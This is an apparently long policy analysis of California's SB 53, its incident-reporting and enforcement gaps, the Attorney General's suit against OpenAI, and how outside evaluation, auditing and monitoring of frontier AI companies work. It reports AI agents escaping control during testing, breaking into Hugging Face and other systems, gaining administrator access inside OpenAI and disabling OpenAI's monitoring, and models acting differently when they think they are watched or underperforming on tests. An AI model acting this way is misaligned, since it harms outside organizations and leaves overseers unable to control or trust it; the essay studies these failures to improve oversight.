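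OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks, but it was higher than anything OpenAI had made public or outsiders had discovered, NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) noted. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

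Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It has published technical and independent reports on the incidents. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

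The incident reports had evidently not supplied the number, since the state had to go this far to get it. It is unclear how many reports have arrived under SB 53. The reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries but gives no count.

The first official figures should come in an annual report that Cal OES must send to the governor and the Legislature beginning January 1, 2027, with the incidents anonymized and combined. If developers read the law as the state did in the Hugging Face case, the report could show very few incidents in a year when OpenAI alone admitted to more than 80 losses of control. The Department of Technology must recommend by the same date whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but the law does not require it to review the definition of a critical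 safety incident.

### Should the definition be wider?

The best argument for a wider definition is in SB 53's own findings, where legislators wrote that timely reports would help the government respond if dangerous new abilities emerged. If an agent breaks into a company without hurting anyone, the break-in is good evidence of such an ability, and a report would give the state time to act before an agent does the same to a hospital. The current definition usually requires an injury, so it excludes most incidents of this kind.

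Wiener has said that choosing the narrower approach over SB 1047 was a mistake. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents," according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). TheWrap reported that the order mentioned the Hugging Face attack. One proposal combines a wider definition with a 48-hour deadline.

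OpenAI also wants the law changed. In August it asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach an outside party's security and compromise its confidential information (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This would be an improvement, but OpenAI's wording is narrow. It would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the Medicare breach, but not the false police tip or agents that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring. It also does not make clear when a company would have to tell the state what it had found.

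The usual objection to a wider definition, that it would flood Cal OES with reports of minor events, has some merit. The advocacy groups' complaint refers to reports that companies were investigating thousands of possible attacks and losses of control. Many of these may be trivial, and if Cal OES received a report every time an AI agent got around a paywall, it might overlook a serious incident.

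But the number of reports depends on which incidents the state requires companies to report. If each of the five companies over SB 53's thresholds reported 80 incidents a year, Cal OES would receive about eight a week, which seems manageable. The state could require prompt reports of any unauthorized entry into someone else's systems and any theft of weights, and let companies list less serious incidents in the quarterly summaries they already send.

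A wider definition would not make companies discover incidents sooner. Anthropic could not have reported its three break-ins within 15 days of when they happened, because it did not yet know about them. The same may be true of OpenAI and the Medicare breach. A deadline that starts at discovery also favors companies that do not look hard for incidents. OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

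SB 53 lets Cal OES pass reports to state and federal officials, but it does not require anyone to warn the organization whose systems an agent has entered. Even if OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to California in June, the law would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

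## What disclosure achieves without outside checks

In the findings at the start of SB 53, legislators wrote that greater transparency can "advance accountability, competition, and public trust." They did not explain how, but the reasoning is familiar. If companies have to publish their safety plans, outsiders can compare them, and a company that promises little looks bad beside its rivals. If a company breaks a promise, somebody notices, and customers, investors, courts or the attorney general penalize it. Managers expect this, so they keep the promise.

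Each step depends on the one before it. Someone has to notice a breach before anyone can punish it, and it is hard to notice a breach of a promise as vague as "we test our models as appropriate."

Anthropic made a somewhat different argument when it endorsed the bill. Without the law, it wrote, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. This seems right about disclosure, since no large company gains by being secretive if all of them have to disclose. But it doesn't seem right about safety work, because a company that tests for two days and admits it can still release its model sooner than one that tests for a month.

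### Comparing what companies publish

The best-known comparison of AI companies' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities first published in 2023. Each company gets one point for every yes on 100 questions, such as whether it discloses where its training data came from, how much computing power it used, and how people use the finished model.

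In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points. IBM came first with 95. The five companies that the San Francisco Public Press had listed as covered by SB 53 did much worse:

| Company | Score out of 100, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| xAI | 14 |

The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the researchers changed many of the questions and added new companies, so those changes may explain part of the fall. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the scores are only a baseline for judging its effects. Many of the questions also concern matters SB 53 does not cover, such as training data.

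The scores suggest that a public ranking puts only limited pressure on companies. The researchers thought that the large developers in the middle of the table avoided the embarrassment of a very low score but had little reason to aim for a high one. That is plausible, since few people choose a chatbot by its maker's transparency score. A high score also does not mean that a model is safe. Companies earn points by disclosing information, and the researchers usually cannot check whether it is true.

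Safety plans are harder to score than this because the important differences are in the wording, but outsiders have still compared them usefully. Readers can see, for example, that Anthropic commits to particular safeguards while OpenAI promises only "appropriate" ones. The first step of the argument for disclosure therefore holds reasonably well, at least for readers with the time and expertise to study the plans.

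### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was the first public test of whether outsiders could catch a company breaking its safety plan. OpenAI released the model in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework required special safeguards for models in that category to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the framework with what OpenAI had published about the model and alleged that the company had released it without those safeguards.

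OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the wording ambiguous. According to its safety report on the model, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy," the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

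The second answer seems stronger. SB 53 lets a company rewrite its plan whenever it likes, so OpenAI could easily have fixed the ambiguity. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI broke the law. The company based its claim about autonomy on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, and it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. An outsider would need to see the detailed results, and perhaps run more tests, to know whether that judgment was reasonable.

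The complaint shows disclosure working about as well as it can. The framework, the risk rating and the safety report were all public, and a small group found a possible violation within about a week. But the dispute depended on evidence that only OpenAI had. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### Breaches that leave no public trace

How easily outsiders can detect a breach depends on what the company promised. If a company does not publish a required report, anyone can see that it is missing. If a company says that its filters block questions about nerve agents, outside researchers can test that claim by asking the released model such questions. But if the company promises 20 working days of testing before release and stops after 18, the only evidence may be in its internal records.

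Many of the most important promises are of this last kind, and the California attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI gives several examples. In the complaint, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to comply with its internal policies. He also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. In another incident, he says, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI itself. If these allegations are true, nobody could have learned of the failures by reading OpenAI's safety plan.

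Employees could fill this gap, but SB 53 protects only some of them. NPR reported that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety.

Companies also disclose some failures themselves. On September 16, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing rogue behavior by its agents and said it would lean toward transparency "even when significance is uncertain," according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. This is some evidence that bad publicity changes what companies do. But a broken promise about testing, unlike that attack, usually has no victim who could report it.

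### What a violation costs

SB 53 allows a penalty against a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send the state a document the law requires;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own safety plan.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, according to the text in AGORA. The law does not specify how to measure severity or count violations. If a company promises to review its monitoring every day and then fails to do so for a month, a court might find one violation or thirty, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $30 million.

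Even the maximum penalty of $1 million is small for companies of this size. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, it is just under 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17 and a half hours of revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, it is 0.002%, or about ten and a half minutes of revenue.

Suppose Alder, the imaginary company whose plan promises 20 working days of outside testing, has just over $500 million in revenue and expects a new model to add $250 million a year, or about $685,000 a day. If Alder cuts the last two days of testing, it gains nearly $1.4 million in sales. That is more than the $1 million maximum penalty for one violation, even if the attorney general is certain to find out. If he has only a one-in-ten chance of finding out and winning, the expected penalty is at most $100,000, or about three and a half hours of the model's sales.

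This calculation leaves out other reasons to comply. Most large companies try to obey the law whatever the fine, and a court's finding that a company had broken its own safety rules could drive away customers and lead to other lawsuits. A company with a good reputation might fear those consequences much more than the fine. But they, too, would follow only if somebody discovered the breach. Raising the maximum fine to $100 million would make Alder more careful, but the missing two days would be just as hard to discover.

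SB 53 gives the attorney general no express power to inspect a company's records, so he has to rely on subpoenas. He also needs staff who can understand what he receives. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists."

Bonta appears to have brought no case under SB 53 during its first eleven months. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies have followed their plans, whether they wrote plans that are hard to violate, or whether Bonta is investigating violations that he has not announced.

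### The legal basis of the suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in November, making two claims under older laws. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission.

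The other claim is public nuisance, an old legal idea that covers conduct harming a community or a considerable number of people, such as polluting a river. According to International Business Times UK, Bonta argues that the potential harm from OpenAI's unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Besides the civil penalties, he wants the court to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

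Bonta may have had good reasons for choosing these laws. The state had concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, so it would have had a weak case that OpenAI should have reported the attack. SB 53 also provides only for penalties, while the older laws let a judge order a company to change how it works. Total penalties under the older laws could also be larger. It would take 400 violations at $2,500 each to equal SB 53's $1 million maximum for one violation, but the total could far exceed that if a court counted every misled customer separately.

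SB 53 could still matter in cases like this one. The California Attorney General's *Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* explains that the Unfair Competition Law makes a violation of any other law "independently actionable." If a company breaks its safety plan, the Attorney General could apparently bring an unfair-competition claim over the breach and ask a judge to order the company to comply.

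Published plans could help private plaintiffs too. After Newsom signed SB 53, the lawyer Lily Li told IAPP that she expected consumers to use companies' disclosures as evidence of unfair or deceptive practices. The four advocacy groups that sued five AI companies in November also relied on the Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs face the extra requirement of having lost money or property, so someone who was merely put at risk by a company's broken promise would probably not qualify.

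Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, sees two ways the state's suit could help. A judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better, and discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened" (Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Myrow, who has covered many cases against technology companies, agreed that lawsuits can reveal how a company really works, but warned that they may not if the parties settle before trial.

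The benefit Ho describes is itself a kind of outside inspection, but it comes late and only after the state knows enough to sue. OpenAI denies Bonta's charge that it stonewalled his investigation. The company says it has briefed his office several times and has not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

Other governments are also looking into the attack. According to Myrow, the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the whole industry, and 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records. In an August letter from several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that its isolated testing environment was isolated. These responses show that a company faces a real threat of legal action once its failure is widely known, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens when a failure stays secret.

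### Evidence from the Toxics Release Inventory

Researchers have closely studied some older disclosure laws. One of the best comparisons for SB 53 is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories above a certain size must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, and the agency publishes the figures. The law does not limit the releases, and factories can report reasonable estimates instead of measuring them.

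James Hamilton, in *Pollution as News* (1995), found that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, in *Information as Regulation* (1997), found that the companies whose share prices fell the most went on to cut their emissions more than other companies in their industries. Reported releases of the chemicals covered from the start fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Other rules probably caused some of that decline, since Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, but the share-price evidence suggests that publication had an effect of its own.

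The weakness was that factories reported on themselves. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton, in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the readings did not always show the large drops that factories reported. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the reported figures also suggested that some factories were not reporting accurately.

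Publication seems to have worked here because it gave investors a number they had not seen before. They could compare one company's pounds of lead with another's and check again the next year, and a company could improve its number by changing how it ran its factories. Safety plans and transparency reports offer no such number. Two AI companies can test for the same danger in different ways and define "high" risk differently. A company can also have weak safeguards for years before a catastrophe reveals them, and there may be no yearly figure that shows the weakness sooner.

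The researchers could question the factories' figures only because the EPA had its own monitors. Outside testers can similarly check an AI model after its release, but nothing comparable measures what a company does with a model before release or during internal use.

Other historical examples give less support to the case for disclosure alone. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) defends AI transparency laws by pointing to earlier laws on drugs, food and cars, which it says made products safer despite fierce opposition from industry. Those laws probably did help. But after the drug thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, Congress required companies to prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it, as well as to disclose its side effects, so it would be a mistake to credit the results to disclosure alone.

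### Whether disclosure is worth having anyway

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls SB 53 a good first step but thinks it would be "woefully inadequate" as a national standard. ARI argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases. The first year fits this prediction, though a single year is little evidence.

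ARI also argues that a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk, and that the law would not require it to act even if it found a serious danger in a model already in use. Both claims are slightly overstated, because an empty plan might not meet the law's definition, and a company that promises in its plan to respond to such a danger must do so. But the criticism is mostly fair. According to ARI, Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough."

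Defenders of disclosure can reply that it adds little burden. The large developers already wrote safety plans and system cards, and OpenAI designed a single governance framework to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. SB 53's safety-plan requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it is hard to believe the complaint from the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, that the law imposed "sweeping restrictions" that would chill entrepreneurship.

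However, companies can challenge disclosure laws in court. xAI is challenging another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data in general terms. It argues, among other things, that the requirement violates its right to free speech. According to Whitmer and Rashkovich, the trial court declined to block the law, and xAI has appealed. A win for xAI would not necessarily threaten SB 53, which concerns safety rather than training data, but companies might try similar arguments against other disclosure rules.

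The defenders' best argument is that disclosure helps legislators write better rules later. When nobody knows which tests work, a state that prescribes one may choose badly. If companies publish different approaches first, legislators can see which ones work. Illinois offers some support for this argument. It modeled its law on California's and added compulsory audits, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law.

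Less of the evidence has come from SB 53 than this argument implies. The incident reports and internal-use summaries, which are the most likely to show legislators what goes wrong inside companies, are confidential. CalMatters reported that in November 2026 a panel of experts appointed by Newsom recommended licensing auditors and protecting more whistleblowers. Newsom had convened the panel after AI agents carried out cyberattacks on governments, banks and private companies. The public had learned of the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's own announcement, not from a report that SB 53 required.

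## Evaluation, audit, certification and monitoring: what outside checking consists of

A state that licenses auditors must also decide what they should do. When Newsom convened his panel, he asked it whether California should set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Krywko pointed out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard for a rigorous audit existed in September 2026.

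People use the word "audit" for at least four different activities. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company with the precise plan, makes one more promise. Before it releases a model, it will test whether the model gives people with basic scientific training significant help in making a biological weapon. If the model does, Alder will not release it without filters that block such help. Outsiders could check this promise in four ways:

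- In an *evaluation*, testers find out whether the model can give that help and whether the filters stop it.
- In an *audit*, an auditor finds out whether Alder did what it promised, or whether the promise was good enough.
- In a *certification*, a certifier decides whether the model or the company meets a published standard.
- In *continuous monitoring*, a monitor watches for changes that would make earlier findings out of date.

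### Testing a model

Testers need access to the model itself, and their results depend heavily on how much access they get. With *black-box access*, they can send the model questions and read its answers. *Gray-box access* adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. With *white-box access*, testers can examine the weights and all of the model's internal activity, and can train it further. *Outside-the-box access* covers related material such as training data, code, logs and the company's own test results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) explains why rigorous audits need more than black-box access. Researchers still disagree about some of the boundaries, such as whether reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is black-box or gray-box access.

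Suppose a tester asks Alder's finished model how to grow a dangerous virus, and it refuses. The tester cannot tell from the refusal whether the model is able to answer. To find out, the tester needs a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, with the filters turned off. Further training can also reveal abilities that ordinary questions do not.

Testers also need information and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that companies give testers anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, testers can design their own tests, fix faulty ones and run them again. The paper proposes three access levels, from black-box access with little information to white-box access with comprehensive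 information. It suggests the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for models whose abilities have increased sharply.

An evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but even a long one cannot prove that the model is harmless, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions. The model may also behave differently during tests. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that frontier models changed their behavior depending on who they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with AI company employees, Krywko wrote. A model could also do well on a safety test because its developer had trained it on the questions.

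"Double-blind" evaluation is a promising remedy for leaked questions. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced one in which outside testers ran confidential questions on one of its models inside a protected computing environment. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small one, so this was more a proof of concept than a test of the most dangerous systems.

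An evaluation also reveals little about the company. If Alder's model passes every outside test, Alder may still have skipped its own.

### Auditing a company: compliance and adequacy

An audit is a systematic outside check of a company's claims or conduct against stated criteria, using evidence the public cannot see. In a *compliance audit*, the auditor checks whether the company followed its plan. In an *adequacy audit*, the auditor judges whether the plan, as the company carries it out, would keep risk acceptably low. The clause that California legislators deleted from SB 53 called for a compliance audit.

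Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, explain how an outsider could check compliance. They prefer the word "review" because "audit" usually implies a more formal process and a higher level of confidence. They sort the evidence into four kinds, which for Alder might be:

- structural evidence, such as a chart showing who is responsible for the biology tests;
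- procedural evidence, such as the internal report on the results;
- operational evidence, such as interviews with the people who ran the tests;
- technical evidence, such as the logs and the testing code.

An auditor who saw only the structural evidence could confirm that Alder had a testing team, but not that the team had tested this model. The "minimalist" review that Homewood and colleagues describe would use only this kind of evidence, so a company could truthfully announce that it had passed such a review while telling the public very little.

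The auditor can compare the company's conduct directly with the wording of the plan, or first break the plan into specific items to check. For Alder, the auditor might check that the testers received the final version of the model, that they finished before the release, and that whoever approved the release had seen the results. This works well for a precise promise like Alder's, but not for a vague one like Birch's.

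An adequacy audit requires more judgment. The auditor needs to know how someone might misuse the model, whether the company's tests measure the right abilities, and how well the filters withstand a determined attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a test of knowledge about pathogens, which may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. If Alder uses such a test on every model, it passes a compliance audit but should fail an adequacy audit. Alder could also fail a compliance audit and pass an adequacy audit, for instance if it misses a deadline by a day.

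The auditor also needs to know how much risk is acceptable, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies' safety plans typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits common in aviation and nuclear power. Without such a limit, two competent auditors could agree on all the facts about Alder and still disagree about whether its plan is adequate.

Outsiders can do part of this checking from published documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, scores companies' plans against a set of criteria. This can reveal gaps in a plan, but not whether the company follows it.

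Compliance audits are therefore easier to start now, though they do nothing to discourage weak promises.

### Certifying against a standard

Certification is familiar from consumer products. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organization, certifies that products meet safety standards, and its mark appears on 22 billion products a year. For many products sold in the European Union, manufacturers can certify their own products and use the CE mark. They must base the certification on tests against agreed standards, keep the technical records and accept legal responsibility. For high-risk products, an accredited outside body must check the design.

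A certificate is useful because buyers can rely on it without reading the evidence behind it, but they still need to know what the standard covers. Anthropic, for example, has a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. That certificate is relevant to whether someone could steal Anthropic's models, but it does not cover whether a model would help make a weapon.

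No comparable standard exists for the safety of frontier models, though there has been more progress on how to conduct evaluations. AEF-1, a standard from a group of AI evaluators, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access for evaluators to assess what they are testing. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives guidance to outside evaluators. The network consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Documents like these can make tests more reliable and easier to compare, but a certifier would still have to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

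Certificates can also mislead people. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares AI certification with the credit ratings that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Government-approved agencies gave their top rating to packages of risky loans, partly because the banks paid them and could go to a competitor. The warning is fair, and AI certifiers would have less evidence to work from, since there is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the decades of data on loan defaults that credit raters had.

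### Monitoring for changes

Findings from the other three activities can soon go out of date. The day after an audit ends, Alder could loosen a filter, connect its model to new software, or give one customer a version with weaker safeguards. Outside monitors would watch for such changes. A company's own monitoring of its AI agents is a separate activity, although an outside monitor might check whether it works.

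The evidence could include records of every change to the filters, logs of new training runs, and automatic tests that repeatedly send the public model the same questions. Some software can detect from a model's answers that the company has replaced or altered it. Checking everything constantly would be wasteful, so auditors could leave constant checks to automated tools. They could review slow-changing matters, such as management procedures, once or twice a year and again after a new release or a serious incident.

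Monitors would detect only what their instruments cover. A program that sends questions to Alder's public model every hour would not detect a different model that Alder uses internally. Monitoring also cannot establish that a system was safe when monitoring began. If Alder's filters were weak from the start and never changed, a monitor looking only for changes would find nothing wrong.

Monitoring matters more now that companies use their own unreleased models so much. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models before release and through external interfaces, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

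### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives the most detailed plan for combining these activities. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organizations that already assess AI companies or might do so. They know the practical problems well, but some of their employers could gain from the demand for audits.

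Under the proposal, auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover adequacy as well as compliance because a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" could easily pass a check of its claims.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

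- deliberate misuse;
- unintended behavior by AI systems;
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model;
- harm that arises from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

This is much broader than SB 53, which covers only catastrophic risk.

**The whole company.** Auditors would examine the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of the company. The paper calls this an *abstraction error* and describes four ways it can happen:

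- The auditor examines the best-known model and misses a riskier one.
- The company changes its settings after the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, for instance when someone splits a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions.
- The public product is well protected, but the computers that store the model's weights are not.

The last of these would be especially serious for Alder, because its filters would not restrain anyone who stole the weights.

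Auditors would therefore examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because, if Alder's records do not account for how it used its chips, it may have trained a model it has not disclosed.

**Access.** The auditors would need much more than documents. They would interview staff, and they might also see unfiltered models, minutes of meetings, incident reports and records of who approved a release. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. This seems right for questions such as whether managers pressed the biology team to finish early, since no one is likely to have written that down.

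To protect a company's secrets, auditors could work on its premises, use computers it monitors, or split the work so that no one person sees everything. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count that against it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

*AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

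| Level | Typical duration | Main evidence | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some internal documents; a few interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months or more | Gray-box access; samples of logs; records of decisions; interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
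| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Records designed to reveal tampering; hardware checks; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

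The paper describes the cost estimates as very uncertain. If they are roughly right, an AAL-2 audit would cost a company just over SB 53's $500 million threshold about 0.2% of its annual revenue, and the biggest developers a much smaller share.

**AAL-1** is a short audit of one system, though some professions would not call it an audit. The auditors run their own tests and read some internal documents, but mostly take the company's word for what it did. They could say, for example, that in three weeks they found no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This would mean only that they found no glaring problems, and the public would learn little about the rest of the company.

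**AAL-2** auditors rely mainly on evidence they have checked themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, and confirm that the model they examined is the one the public uses. They can detect carelessness, weak security and selective reporting of good results. They still assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

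**AAL-3** auditors can examine any part of the company and watch major decisions as they happen. They should detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. Their conclusions should be highly likely to be true, unless someone has tampered with the monitoring equipment or several people have conspired to mislead them.

**AAL-4** auditors assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. They check even the chips for tampering, and they keep looking for ways to defeat their own methods. The idea comes from arms control, and according to the paper, this level might be necessary for an agreement between the United States and China. Even AAL-4 could fail if someone invented a completely new way to evade it.

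The levels are a useful vocabulary because auditors who use them must state what they have taken on trust. But each level combines features that do not always go together, such as the audit's length and the auditors' access to models and staff. A company might give auditors white-box access for only two weeks, or let them interview everyone for a year without showing them an unfiltered model. Neither audit would fit neatly into one level.

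In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing practice as AAL-1. Most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users, and assessments were usually one-off tests of models. They wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they defined it, did not yet exist, but they also counted METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

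By September, the heads of leading companies had committed to giving outside assessors access similar to that of employees, according to GovAI. Depending on what the assessors are allowed to see, this could bring those companies to AAL-2 or higher.

### One promise and six ways it could fail

Suppose Alder announces that it has tested its new model, found that it could help with biological weapons, and released it with filters. At least six things could be wrong with this announcement. The levels in the table are rough estimates based on what the paper says auditors could detect at each level.

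| What went wrong | Who would most likely find it | Lowest level likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's testers missed a way around the filters | Outside evaluators | AAL-1 if standard methods work, otherwise AAL-2 |
| Alder tested one version and released another | A compliance auditor | AAL-2 |
| The test measured textbook knowledge, not practical help | An adequacy auditor | AAL-1 if the auditor sees the questions, otherwise AAL-2 |
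| An engineer loosened the filters a month after release | A monitor | AAL-2 if the audit is still under way, otherwise AAL-3 |
| Staff use a more capable model that Alder never disclosed or tested | An auditor who examines the whole company | AAL-3 |
| Managers hid a test in which the filters failed | A compliance auditor with deep access | AAL-3, or AAL-4 if they also tampered with the monitoring |

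The table omits certifiers because they learn about such faults only through testing, auditing or monitoring. If Alder had a certificate based on an AAL-1 audit, the public might take it as proof that nobody had hidden a failed test, even though the auditors had never checked for that.

Even if the outside evaluators did excellent work, they could miss most of these problems. They might find the hole in the filters within days, but they would not know which version Alder had tested or what its managers had hidden. A compliance auditor might discover both and still approve the useless textbook test, because Alder had run it exactly as promised.

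Alder promised to test models before releasing them. It never released the undisclosed model, so it has kept this promise, and a compliance auditor who looked only at it would have nothing to report. An adequacy auditor should object that the promise doesn't cover what staff or a thief could do with an unreleased model.

Suppose instead that nothing went wrong, and that Alder's filters stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon. An AAL-4 auditor could confirm that figure with great confidence, but someone would still have to decide whether letting one attempt in 100 through is acceptable.

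## What outside assessors have found, and what they were allowed to see

In October 2025, METR was reviewing Anthropic's written arguments about the risks from its models. A year later, four METR researchers were finishing an eleven-week study of the company's internal data. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, also examined how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. A British government institute tested one of Anthropic's models. These outside assessors found weak arguments, errors and security gaps. They worked on terms the companies had agreed to, and some of their most important evidence is still secret.

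### Checking Anthropic's arguments

Anthropic writes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR checks the reasoning. An early example was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 doing something on their own that would later contribute to a catastrophe. METR's reviewers read an unredacted draft, received written answers to their questions and interviewed staff.

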